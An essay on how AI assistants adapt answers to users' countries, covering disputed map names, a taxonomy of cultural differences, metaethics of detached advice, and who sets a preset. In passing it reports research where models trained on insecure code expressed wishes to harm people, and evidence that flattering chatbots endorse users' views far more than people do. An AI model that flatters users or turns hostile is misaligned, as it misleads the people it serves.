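The computer scientists Katharina Reinecke and Abraham Bernstein built an early cultural preset that went well beyond formats. MOCCA was an online to-do list that changed its layout to suit the user's cultural background. It asked where people had lived and for how long. It then took those countries' scores on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy and discomfort with uncertainty, and averaged them by time spent in each place. Someone with 20 years in a country that scored 80 and 10 years in one that scored 20 would get

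(20 × 80 + 10 × 20) / 30 = 60.

Rules then turned the scores into design choices, including how much information to show at once and how much guidance to give.

Reinecke and Bernstein reported in 2011 that people worked 22% faster with the adapted version than with an unadapted one, and made fewer clicks and errors. In 2013 they compared MOCCA's layouts with those that 105 Rwandan, Swiss, Thai and multicultural users preferred, and concluded that the method was feasible. Because the 2011 comparison used only one unadapted version, the adapted layouts may simply have been better for everybody. Giving some people a layout meant for another culture would be a stronger test.

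MOCCA had two advantages that a preset for advice lacks. It treated each person's culture as a mixture, so it didn't have to class someone who had moved from A to B under only one country. It also had a measure of success that users from any country would accept, since everyone wants to finish a to-do list quickly and without mistakes. If the rules were wrong about Thai users, the error could show up in the timings. For a conversation about a daughter's marriage, parents in A and B don't agree on what would count as success.

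### Names, borders and flags

Even the shared data becomes political when contributors name places. The Unicode Consortium's *Country/Region (Territory) Names* has special rules for "geopolitically sensitive names". Translators may use either "Falkland" or "Malvinas", whichever is customary in their language, and a variant form gives both, with the customary one first. The full entry for Hong Kong refers to China, while the short one is just "Hong Kong". The general advice is to choose names that are acceptable to the largest audience and least likely to offend. That is sensible for a menu, but it gives large groups of easily offended people more weight than small ones.

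A list can cause trouble just by what it includes. When developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, took their country list from CLDR, the list gained Diego Garcia, the Canary Islands and other places that aren't countries. Contributors disputed the additions, and someone reported them as a critical bug.

The usual technical fix is to give each country its own version. *Coding for the world, part 8*, Docusign's advice to developers, suggests choosing which version of a disputed border to show based on the user's IP address, which roughly reveals their location, so that everyone is happy. This is adaptive neutrality applied to maps, and Google has tried it on a large scale.

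In early 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". According to Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S*, people in the United States would see the new name, people in Mexico the old one, and everyone else both. The label elsewhere became "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)" (Michigan Public, 2025). Google described showing different names as its longstanding practice when official names vary between countries. It identifies a phone user's country from the SIM card, network and locale, while people on the web can select a region.

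The rule treats the two countries alike, and Mexicans still saw the name they wanted, but Mexico objected to what Google was showing Americans. In a letter reported in La Nación's *México recurrirá a "tribunales" si Google insiste*, the Mexican government argued that Trump's decree renamed only the part of the Gulf over the US continental shelf, not the parts belonging to Mexico and Cuba. Google refused to change its policy, according to Associated Press' *Mexico awaits new response from Google* (2025). In May 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum announced that Mexico had sued, CBS News' *Mexico says it's suing Google* reports. According to The Express Tribune, she told reporters that Mexico accepted the new name for waters next to the US coast, and that a court had issued a preliminary ruling but the outcome was still pending. Texas Public Radio (2025) describes that ruling as an order to restore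 the original name.

Separate versions therefore didn't settle the dispute, and they left Google with decisions it couldn't make just by following a rule. Even using official names isn't purely mechanical, because officials can be under pressure too. *Inside the Frantic Push to Change Online Maps* (Levinthal, 2025) describes emails that show the director of the US Geological Survey overseeing a "chaotic" effort to get agencies and map companies to adopt the name.

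By August 2026 Google was also using "Lake America" in some circumstances for Lake Ontario, which the United States shares with Canada. Another map company kept the old name, according to *Lake Ontario or Lake America?* (Viviani, 2026). In October Trump told a crowd that he had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about renaming the Atlantic, and Pichai reportedly declined, according to *Google sounds like it's had enough* (Schenck, 2026). If that account is right, Google itself decides how far to follow official names.

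Maps of disputed borders have followed the same pattern. In 2019 Apple's maps began showing Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine five years earlier, as part of Russia, but only to users in Russia. Ukraine's foreign minister protested publicly, although users in Ukraine did not see that version. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Apple marked Crimea as Ukrainian for users outside Russia. Users in Russia and Ukraine could now each see their own government's position, but the two governments still disagreed about Crimea.

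With flags, the objection came from people who received the local version. iPhones set to mainland China don't display the Taiwanese flag emoji. In 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that a bug in the code that hides it could crash apps when someone typed "Taiwan" or received the flag. The next year Apple removed the flag from the emoji keyboard on phones set to Hong Kong or Macau, though people there could still receive it or paste it in. This happened during large protests in Hong Kong against Beijing's influence, and some users there saw the change as a concession to China, because the setting had put them on a side that many of them rejected.

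Giving everyone the same version can also fail. The time-zone map in Windows 95 coloured eight pixels of Kashmir a different green from the rest of India, so the disputed territory looked as if it weren't Indian. *The Guardian* reported in 2004 that India banned the product and Microsoft recalled 200,000 copies. The Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen later said that the company made a special version for India and soon stopped highlighting regions on the map. Removing the highlighting worked because people don't need to see international borders to set a clock. An assistant can leave borders out of an answer about time zones too, but a user who asks which country owns Kashmir wants to know about the border.

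### Five classes of difference

In the Gulf and Crimea cases, a government objected to what people in another country saw, but people in Jersey don't mind that Americans write the month first. This suggests testing any difference between two settings by showing people in each place the answer that users in the other would get, and seeing whether they object.

An operator can build a sorting procedure around that test. For each question, the operator collects the answers under every setting. Where they differ in substance, reviewers from both countries go through these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

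1. Do the answers differ only in how they write or read the same information? Then the difference is one of *format*.
2. Does the right answer depend on a fact that the user left out, such as the country whose law applies? Then the difference comes from *missing context*, and once the user supplies the fact, every setting should give the same answer.
3. Does the answer depend on what people around the user expect, and do reviewers from each country accept that the other's answer is right over there? Then it is a *social convention*.
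4. Do the answers make incompatible claims about who owns something, what happened or what a thing is, or use names that imply such claims? Then it is a *disputed fact or name*.
5. Would people who agreed on all the facts and customs still disagree about what someone ought to do? Then it is a *value judgment*.

Reviewers who all come from one country could easily mistake their own values for conventions. When reviewers disagree about how to classify a change, the operator should choose the class further down the list, because treating a convention as a value judgment adds a sentence of explanation for the user, whereas treating a value judgment as a convention hides a stance.

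The four test questions and a few others come out as follows:

| Question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What day is 03/04/2027? | Format | A and B read the same digits in a different order |
| Is this contract enforceable? | Missing context | The answer depends on whose law governs the contract |
| What should I give my boss? | Social convention | People in A can accept that a card is right in B |
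| Which country does the border region belong to? | Disputed fact | Each country rejects what the other's users read |
| Should Taiwan be in a list of countries? | Disputed name | The list looks like a format but implies a claim about status |
| Does my adult daughter legally need my consent to marry? | Missing context | The law of the country where she marries settles it |
| Should I stop her? | Value judgment | Parents can agree on the law and local custom and still disagree |

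The two questions about the daughter show why operators should sort individual questions rather than whole topics. A preset for "family matters" would cover both. If the model treated them as one question, parents in B might learn that the law gives them no say and take this as advice to say nothing, while parents in A might learn that local custom expects their consent and assume the law requires it.

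Adaptive neutrality is plausible for formats and missing context, because nobody in A thinks the answer for B is wrong. It is nearly as plausible for conventions, as long as the setting allows for people who don't follow the custom. With a disputed fact, an operator can treat A and B identically and still satisfy neither, as Google found. It is better to give the same answer under both settings as the model would give with no setting, and to say which government makes each claim. That won't work for value judgments, because a father who asks what to do wants advice.

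Some cases fall into several classes at once. Korean verb endings, for example, signal a level of politeness. An assistant writing in Korean has to choose one, so the choice looks like a matter of format. The expected ending also depends on custom, such as whether colleagues of the same age use informal forms. And the choice can express a view about rank. If a user asks for messages between spouses and the model makes only the wife's deferential, it implies that she ranks below her husband.

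The preset should separate what the language requires from what the model assumes. The language requires some level of politeness, so the preset can start with a courteous level for everybody. Custom can justify a different level when the user has described the relationship. The model shouldn't infer from sex or job title alone that one person ranks below another, and it can offer a second version if the level matters.

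A present for one's boss can also move from one class to another. If the boss is a public official about to award a contract to the user's brother, a valuable gift may be a bribe, however normal such gifts are in A, so neither setting should treat it as a question of manners.

### A floor under the settings

The gift example suggests that some answers should stay the same under every preset, whatever local people think. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on aligning AI with diverse values, develop this into a general design. They argue that developers shouldn't train AI to match what populations prefer, because many widely held preferences harm the people who hold them. Their examples include *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. In the World Values Survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is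 common to get a job this way. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

Kazeev and Phan describe these attitudes as rational responses to bad institutions. A model that helped people act on them would make the institutions harder to change. The problem extends beyond poorer countries. In another survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

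Their design has three layers:

- On the surface, the model adapts freely. This covers language, formality, date formats, holidays and assumptions about diet, as well as missing context such as jurisdiction, where they consider a clarifying question the best option.
- In the middle are legitimate value trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation. Here the model may adapt its actual recommendations. A value belongs in this layer if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and the model can follow either side without breaking the floor.
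- The floor consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No local preference may override it.

The four parts of the floor have different roles. If *C*(*a*) measures how well an answer *a* solves the user's real problem, the model should choose

the *a* with the highest *C*(*a*), subject to *a* being accurate, honest and lawful.

A model can't sacrifice some honesty to make an answer more useful. Refusing always satisfies the three constraints but scores badly on competence, so it is a last resort. OpenAI promises that localization may change an answer's tone but not its facts. This design permits more adaptation than that, because recommendations in the middle layer may differ too.

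Formats, missing context and conventions fit easily into the upper two layers. Kazeev and Phan would let a model adapt to almost any local format, but not to imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". The remark is probably a joke, but an American who asks for an oven temperature needs it in Fahrenheit, and the example shows how easily a designer's own preference can become a rule for everyone.

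Disputed facts and names don't have a layer of their own. Under the accuracy constraint, neither setting A nor setting B can say that the other side's claim "has no basis" if that side can point to a treaty. Kazeev and Phan would let a model comply with laws that require omissions, but not assert what it represents as false. Names are harder because "Gulf of America" isn't true or false the way a statement about a treaty is, so two models could both satisfy the accuracy constraint while using rival names for the same water.

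One obvious objection is that the floor is itself cultural. Accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness could be Western Enlightenment values presented as common sense, which would make the floor another preset, and one that nobody can switch off. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but they reply that a tester can check each of these targets without asking what a population prefers. The tester can check accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They think attitudes to gender roles, by contrast, can be checked only against people's preferences.

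The reply is strong for accuracy. A bridge designed with the wrong load calculations falls down in both A and B, so even a government that dislikes the correct calculations needs them. The reply also holds up fairly well for honesty, although cultures differ about polite untruths. Kazeev and Phan accept that a model may help write a flattering sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent testimonials.

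Competence is less secure, because somebody has to decide which outcome counts. Kazeev and Phan say that competence should be judged by the user's goal, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate trade-off. If the father's goal is to prevent the marriage, the most competent advice is whatever achieves that, perhaps telling him which relatives could put the most pressure on his daughter. This advice could be accurate, honest and, in many countries, lawful. Lawfulness gives the daughter little extra protection, since Kazeev and Phan define it by how predictably rules apply and not by whether the rules are just. If A's law required a father's consent and the courts applied it predictably to every woman, a model could help the father enforce it without breaching any of the three constraints.

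They clearly want the floor to exclude more than this, since they say its commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. In some cases accuracy can be enough. For example, they cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and evidence that it harms children can count against that belief. But someone could believe that people of different castes ought to live apart without getting any facts wrong. To rule that out, the floor needs a principle such as the equal standing of persons, and then the reply about external benchmarks no longer covers the whole floor.

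An operator can still adopt such a principle, and probably should for the daughter's sake. Patten's fair opportunity for self-determination would work, since it already rules out helping parents stop a marriage she wants. Many people in A would accept that limit, but the operator would have to defend it to those who wouldn't as a moral commitment, because benchmark results won't justify it.

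## Deciding whether the preset reports a culture's norms or endorses them

Even with a floor in place, an operator has to decide how setting A will word its advice to the father. The advice could be "People here expect a daughter to wait for her parents' consent" or "You should ask her to wait." Either might lead him to do the same thing, but the second supports him against his daughter. Whether a preset can be neutral about value judgments depends a good deal on this choice.

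### Three ways to answer the father

The assistant can report what people in a country think, advise the father from within that country's norms, or give him a bare verdict:

| Form | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Most people in A expect a daughter to wait for her parents' consent | Most people in B expect a daughter to decide for herself |
| Advice from within | By A's customs, you should ask her to wait | By B's customs, you shouldn't ask her to wait |
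| Bare verdict | You should ask her to wait | You shouldn't ask her to wait |

Both reports can be true because they describe different populations. Both pieces of advice can also be true, just as one card game can require players to follow suit while another doesn't.

The verdicts are harder to reconcile. "By A's customs, the father ought to ask the daughter to wait" is consistent with "By B's customs, the father ought not to ask her to wait", since the two claims concern different customs. But without the reference to customs, "The father ought to ask her to wait" and "The father ought not to ask her to wait" can't both be true of the same father, unless a person can have a duty to do something and also a duty not to do it.

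Dropping the words "you should" doesn't help. "Ask her to wait" is also a verdict, and chatbots often give advice in that form.

### Advice from a point of view the adviser doesn't share

People often give advice based on norms they don't hold. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses two examples from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In one, Raz goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and warns him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz isn't a vegetarian and doesn't think the meat is a reason to avoid the dish. He is speaking from a vegetarian's point of view, and his friend understands this. In the other, an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know Jewish law well asks a Catholic friend who is an expert on it what he should do. The Catholic tells him what the law requires, and both know that this isn't what the Catholic himself thinks his friend ought to do.

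Raz called these detached statements. The same words from a fellow vegetarian would be a committed statement, because that speaker accepts the norm. Raz also had in mind the lawyer who tells a client that he ought to pay £80 in income tax without believing that anyone has a moral duty to pay it.

A detached statement is about what the norms require, which can differ from what people think they require. The Catholic expert could be right about rabbinical law even if most of his friend's congregation were wrong about it, and he can apply the law to a case that nobody has asked the congregation about.

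This is the best defence of adaptive neutrality, because it explains how one adviser can give two people opposite advice without lying to either or changing its mind. The Catholic could advise both an Orthodox Jew and a vegetarian and remain consistent. An assistant could likewise work out what A's norms imply for a father in A and what B's norms imply for a father in B, and it would give the father in A the answer for B if he asked for it.

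Philosophers disagree about what a detached statement means. Let *I* stand for "the father intends to live by A's customs". There are two ways to turn the advice into a conditional:

- Narrow: *I* → *O*(*w*). If he intends to live by A's customs, he ought to ask her to wait.
- Wide: *O*(*I* → *w*). He ought to make it the case that, if he intends to live by A's customs, he asks her to wait.

McBride rejects the narrow reading because it would let people create duties for themselves just by forming intentions. On the wide reading, the father can comply either by asking her to wait or by giving up his intention to live by A's customs. The advice means only that he can't consistently keep the intention and refuse to ask. A good preset would make clear that he can give up the intention, because a father may not realize this.

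On the wide reading, "If you intend to be a serial killer, murder several people" is also a genuine requirement of consistency, an uncomfortable consequence that McBride accepts. The norm against murder is stronger, so the person should comply by dropping the intention. Detached advice can therefore be correct on its own terms and still be advice that nobody should follow, so the floor has to cover it too.

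Swaminathan, in *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment*, doubts that Raz's examples are normative statements. It is paradoxical to make a moral statement while disavowing it, as in "You should ask her to wait, but I don't accept that you should," but there is no paradox in "By A's customs you should ask her to wait, but I don't accept that you should." If Swaminathan is right, the qualified sentence describes a set of norms and leaves open what the father ought to do. That suits an operator who wants to be neutral, but it makes the assistant less of an adviser.

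The legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida, whom McBride quotes, calls detached statements "either pointless or uninformative". This objection is unfair to the Catholic expert, who knows things that his friend doesn't. McBride suggests imagining that the meat in the dish is disguised, so that Raz's remark at the dinner party tells his friend something new about what to do. The objection is stronger against a national preset. A father who grew up in A has known its marriage customs all his life. The assistant can help him apply them, for example by suggesting which relative should talk to his daughter first. But if he is torn between the custom and his daughter, stating the custom only repeats one side of his dilemma. Detached advice about A's customs would be most useful to a newcomer, such as a man from B whose daughter wants to marry into a family in A.

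### What a bare verdict would commit someone to

An operator may therefore be tempted to let the assistant say "You should ask her to wait" in A and "You shouldn't" in B. Whether these verdicts contradict each other depends on the metaethical question of what moral judgments are.

It also matters whose judgment a verdict is. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that today's models have no ethics of their own because engineers decide which values to train into them. Lu says an AI would have its own ethics only if it could derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu's low estimate of how well models reason may already be out of date, but the conclusion still applies to verdicts given under a preset, because someone other than the model wrote the setting that changes them.

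Moral realists hold that some moral judgments are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right and the two families are alike in every relevant way, at least one setting gives a false verdict. But if relatives in A would cut off a daughter who married without consent, waiting might be better for her there, and a realist could accept both verdicts. To tell these cases apart, a tester can describe the same family, with the same consequences, under both settings. If the verdict still changes, the setting has added a moral premise and not just a fact about A.

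A realist who is unsure which verdict is right might still want presets as a hedge. Suppose that exactly one verdict is right, that half the users live in each country, and that the operator is 70% confident in B's verdict. If everyone gets B's verdict, there is a 30% chance that everyone gets bad advice. With presets, half the users get bad advice whichever verdict is right. Presets therefore rule out the worst case, but they raise the expected share of users who get bad advice from 30% to 50%.

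Dividing moral answers evenly is also odd. The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that people handle moral disagreements differently from clashes of preference. Two friends who can't agree on whether to play tennis or see a film should look for an even-handed solution, but someone who thinks a plan is seriously wrong needn't compromise with someone who likes it. Presets that give each country its preferred verdict treat the daughter's marriage like the choice between tennis and a film.

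J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, held instead that ordinary moral judgments are all false, because they presuppose an objective authority that nothing has. On this view, both verdicts are false, but reports of a culture's norms and qualified advice can still be true.

Relativists allow that both verdicts could be true, which seems to make their view more useful to an operator. But they make truth depend on some standard, and with a preset the operator picked that standard, not the father or anyone speaking to him. This causes different problems for different relativists.

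Gilbert Harman's 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended" analyses judgments about what a particular person ought to do as *Ought*(*p*, *d*, *c*, *m*): person *p* ought to do *d*, given considerations *c* and motivating attitudes *m*. The speaker assumes that the person and the audience share those attitudes. The formula has no term for a country. If a father in A doesn't care about the custom, no setting can make the verdict true of him, because *m* depends on what he cares about, and the operator chose setting A based on where he lives.

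Many contextualists say instead that the speaker's own standard determines whether "You should" is true. If the speaker is the company that runs the assistant in both countries, it presumably has one standard, so its two verdicts contradict each other. Alternatively, the setting could supply the standard, making "You should" short for "By A's customs, you should". Both verdicts can then be true, but the father has no way to tell that the reference to customs has been left out.

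John MacFarlane develops the view in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) that a claim's truth can depend on the standard of whoever assesses it. Taste is his simplest case, and extending the view to family morals would take further argument. If the extension works, the father can correctly call the verdict true while his daughter correctly calls it false, and the setting affects neither assessment.

MacFarlane also thinks speakers should, if challenged, take back a claim that is false by their current standard. Someone who praised a sweet wine at twenty and can't stand it at forty will withdraw the praise. Suppose the father's family moves from A to B and the assistant's setting changes with them. A speaker whose standard had really changed would withdraw last month's advice, but the assistant will probably just give the new advice unless the operator has planned for the change.

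David Wong offers the most support of any relativist for presets that give verdicts. He argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that more than one morality is true but not all are, because moralities have functions, such as making cooperation possible, and some perform them badly. He also thinks a morality must be justifiable to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A custom that kept daughters obedient by deceiving them about their choices would fail this requirement. Both verdicts could then be right if A's customs and B's customs each belong to an adequate morality, which the operator would have to judge.

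Expressivists deny that the verdicts state facts. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that calling stealing wrong shows disapproval, much as a tone of horror would, rather than describing stealing. For Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), a moral judgment expresses the speaker's acceptance of certain norms, which tends to guide what the speaker does and defends in discussion. On either view, the two verdicts express conflicting attitudes, and the difficulty for presets is sincerity. If someone told fathers each morning to stand firm and each afternoon to give way, depending on who was paying, listeners would conclude that the person had no real attitude on the matter.

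A speaker could give both verdicts sincerely by holding one unchanging attitude, that people should follow the customs of the place where they live. The verdicts would then be consistent on almost any metaethical view, and even a realist could believe the principle. But it is a moral principle with opponents in both countries, including everyone who has tried to reform a custom. An operator who relies on it sides with A's traditionalists against A's dissenters, who may include the daughter.

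### Does role play make every answer detached?

Defenders of presets could respond that a model never gives a verdict of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, so if the text so far introduces a helpful assistant, the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly write.

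The model doesn't have to settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who hasn't chosen an object. When asked at the end to reveal the object, the model names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates the reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. The researchers conclude that a chatbot's behaviour is "role-play all the way down" and that the underlying model has no true voice.

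On this account, a model under setting A is like an actor playing a part, and "You should ask her to wait" is one of its lines. Switching settings would be no more insincere than playing a strict father in one film and an easygoing one in the next. Every answer would be detached, meaning that the model gives it without endorsing A's norms, whether or not it includes the words "by A's customs".

But cinema audiences know that they are watching a film, and the father may not know that the assistant is playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending money would take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. Their argument is also mainly about models before post-training. They say it is unclear how well the role-play picture fits post-trained models, which are the ones operators deploy.

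*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the picture to finished assistants. A model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model to give a certain answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This explains why models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, and why a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

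If presets behave in the same way, training a model to tell fathers "You should ask her to wait" might also make the Assistant more like the kind of person who says this, with that person's likely views on schooling, religion or women's work. Marks and colleagues describe a remedy for the code example. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model malicious, because writing it is then a sign of following instructions. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Training examples in which the father asks what A's customs require, and the Assistant answers on those terms, should likewise be less likely to change the Assistant's character. This extrapolates from code to customs, but it gives a maker a practical reason to prefer detached wording.

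Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI does. At one extreme, the model is a neutral machine for running simulations, and at the other, it has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. A defender of presets could describe the model as an actor with no views of its own to betray only if it is the neutral machine.

How long a role lasts also matters. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, discuss an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers about beliefs in a thin sense, where a system has a belief if attributing it helps explain and predict the system's behavior. If a model never drops a character, saying that it plays the character predicts nothing more than saying that it has the character's beliefs, so in the thin sense it has them. Berger and Dung add that the model's internal workings might still show a difference, and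 that nobody has settled how persistent a role can be before it stops being one.

It therefore matters whether the preset is in a system prompt or trained into the model. When an operator removes a system prompt, the model drops A's outlook, which looks like role play. A separate version trained to keep that outlook permanently is closer to having A's values, so its defenders can't easily describe its advice as detached.

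Even a system prompt may not keep the assistant detached, depending on what counts as the speaker. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to a particular conversation thread, not to the model as a whole. In that case, the father in A and a father in B are talking to different quasi-agents, each of which may keep the same outlook throughout its conversation. The charge of insincerity is then much weaker, because no single speaker changes its attitudes with the setting. But the adviser to the father in A then consistently supports A's customs, as critics of presets complain.

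A defender might say that the role-playing assistant speaks for somebody else. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss this idea using Philip Nickel's example of an eight-year-old who is sent to buy flour and voices his father's request. They object that a general chatbot usually speaks for no clear person, because an algorithm generates its words without anyone's direct involvement. They grant that the idea fits better when an organization endorses all of its system's output in advance, as when a police department uses AI to issue traffic fines.

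A ministry that writes its own preset might be in that position. If the ministry endorses the outputs, "You should ask her to wait" is its own verdict, not a detached statement. If the assistant can instead interpret the ministry's wishes, its outputs are claims about what the ministry believes. Either way, the outputs don't represent the culture of A.

Williams and Bayne also reject the idea that talking to a chatbot is just make-believe, like children treating a cardboard box as a fire engine. Modern chatbots are far more like human speakers than calculators are, because they explain, defend and withdraw what they say. They conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day. The toddler meets only some of the requirements for assertion, such as partly understanding the words. If Williams and Bayne are right, an operator can't excuse a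 bare verdict by claiming that the chatbot wasn't really saying anything.

### When the listener doesn't know

Both of Raz's examples depend on shared knowledge. The Orthodox Jew's friend knows that he is asking what to do according to his religion, and the vegetarian knows that Raz eats meat. In most conversations, though, people who hear "You should" take the speaker to accept the norm, unless they can tell otherwise from the words or the situation.

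An operator may have chosen setting A without telling the father. The father asked what he should do, not what A's customs require, and he may think he is getting an impartial opinion. He will hear the answer as committed even if the operator meant it as detached. Honest speakers often make it clear when they aren't speaking for themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule, with an exception for explicitly playing devil's advocate or another character, which Anthropic calls "performative assertions". That exception doesn't cover a preset the user can't see, because nothing has made the role explicit.

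A few words in the answer would help more than a notice in the settings menu, because people may repeat the advice to others who haven't seen the menu. The father may tell his daughter, "Even the assistant agrees with me," and she would have no reason to think that the assistant would have agreed with her in B.

Qualifying phrases also tend to disappear as a conversation goes on. The assistant may begin with "By A's customs, you should ask her to wait". The father asks, "So I should ask her to wait?", and the assistant answers, "Yes." The reply isn't false if both of them still have the customs in mind, but the father may not by then. Repeating the phrase in every sentence would be tiresome. It matters most in the first piece of advice, in any summary, and whenever the user seems to be asking for a final answer.

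Two tests can show whether an answer is detached. A tester can add "but I take no position on whether you should" to it. Detached wording will still make sense, but a verdict will sound contradictory. The tester can also ask, under each setting, "Leaving local custom aside, what should I do?" A detached assistant should give much the same answer under A and B, because the settings were meant to supply only the local custom, which the question sets aside. If the assistant still favours making the daughter wait under setting A but not under B, the setting has changed the model's own advice.

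The operator also has to decide how the model should answer that question. The model could ask the father what worries him about the marriage, tell him what his daughter is legally free to do, and help him think about how each choice might affect her and their relationship. Even this careful answer relies on the floor, since it implies that her wishes count.

### Actions can't be detached

AI agents increasingly act for people as well as talk to them. Suppose the daughter and her fiancé try to book a room at a hotel in A, where most people disapprove of unmarried couples sharing one. If the hotel's assistant tells them, "By A's customs, you shouldn't share a room", they can treat that as information and book anyway. If it refuses the booking, they don't get the room, even if it adds that it is refusing only from the point of view of A's customs.

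Ranking job applicants raises the same problem. Under setting A, an assistant could truthfully explain that many local employers favour people with family connections, a practice called *wasta* that Kazeev and Phan criticize. But if it then moves those applicants to the top of the list, someone without connections loses an interview. The assistant can also describe incompatible customs under the two settings without contradicting itself, but if the settings rank the same applicants differently, only one ranking can decide who gets the last interview place.

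People can act on a norm without endorsing it, as when judges apply laws they dislike or hotel clerks enforce rules they think are silly. That defends the clerk's sincerity, but it doesn't help the couple who are refused a room. On McBride's reading, the father can set detached advice aside by dropping his intention to live by the custom. The couple can't undo the refusal that way, and they may never have intended to live by A's customs. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a role-playing system that can send emails or use a bank account has real effects on the world.

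An operator can often have the assistant describe a norm instead of acting on it. For example, instead of rejecting applicants, the assistant can show a recruiter how local employers would probably rank them and why, and leave the decision to the recruiter. This works only if the recruiter reviews the ranking, because if recruiters approve whatever the assistant suggests, the assistant is in effect making the decision.

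When the assistant has to act alone, whether it should follow the preset's customs depends on whom the action affects. A user in A who asks it to order a present for her boss can reasonably expect it to follow A's customs, since she chose the errand and can change the order. For hiring, bookings and other actions that restrict people who didn't choose the setting, the operator should use the same criteria under A and B, unless a law that the floor permits requires different ones.

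Some requests fall between the two. If the father asks the assistant to email his relatives and urge them to talk to his daughter, the assistant is helping him make his own statement. It should write in his name, without adding that an impartial adviser agrees, and show him the draft before sending it. Under either setting, the floor rules out an email asking the relatives to threaten her.

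## Choosing whose version of the culture the preset follows

The phrase "by A's customs" assumes that people in A agree about what their customs are. Often they don't, so whoever writes setting A has to decide whose version it will follow. Suppose a survey in A asks whether an adult daughter should wait for her parents' consent before she marries. 62% say she should wait and 38% say the decision is hers. Suppose also that A has a reforming government, whose family ministry runs a campaign telling parents not to interfere. The setting could then follow any of four targets:

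| Target | What the assistant tells the father |
|---|---|
| The government's position | The family ministry advises parents to leave the decision to their daughter |
| The majority view | By custom in A, you should ask her to wait |
| The full spread of views | Most people in A would ask her to wait, but nearly four in ten would leave it to her; here are the reasons each side gives |
| The user's own outlook | You've said that family unity matters most to you, so you may want to ask her to wait |

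### What speaks for each target

Governments usually publish their positions, so an operator can look them up and a critic can check whether the preset follows them. For questions about law, school holidays or official spellings, the government's position is the right target. But governments have views on only some family matters, and those views can differ from the public's. In this case, setting A would contradict most parents in A, and its advice might reverse after an election. Where voters can't remove the government, as in the UAE, the preset may just be another outlet for official opinion.

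If everyone in A must get the same answer, the majority's answer is the one the fewest people will reject. It is also usually what a newcomer wants to know. However, "what most people think" can mean what most people would do themselves or what most consider socially appropriate. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US both questions about situations where a custom clashes with someone's preference, such as a dinner guest who would rather eat while the food is hot than wait for the host. In Brazil and India, participants were more willing to follow the preference themselves than to call doing so appropriate, while in the US and South Africa the reverse was true. The gaps were modest, but an operator who polls people in A has to choose which question to ask.

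Reporting the full spread of views is the most accurate way to describe A, and it treats the 38% as part of the country. But it makes the answer longer and doesn't tell the father what to do. Somebody also has to decide how rare a view can be before the assistant leaves it out. Telling the father that 62% of people agree with him may add to the pressure on his daughter.

Reflective neutrality means matching the user's own outlook. It imposes nobody else's outlook on him, but the assistant has to learn or guess his religion and politics, and it may flatter him. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust such chatbots more. The daughter probably loses most, since an assistant that closely fits her father's outlook gives him little reason to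 consider hers.

### What the 38% experience

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. To calculate it, take the difference for each answer, ignore any minus signs, add the differences and halve the total. A preset that follows the majority says "wait" every time, while 62% of the population does, so the distance is

½ × (|1 − 0.62| + |0 − 0.38|) = ½ × (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38.

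Halving stops each misplaced answer from counting twice. In this case, the distance also equals the share of people who get an answer they reject.

That burden falls entirely on the 38%, who never hear their own view when they ask, while the 62% always do. The assistant also tells the 38% that the view they reject is their own culture's. A father who wanted help standing up to his brothers would hear their arguments again from the assistant.

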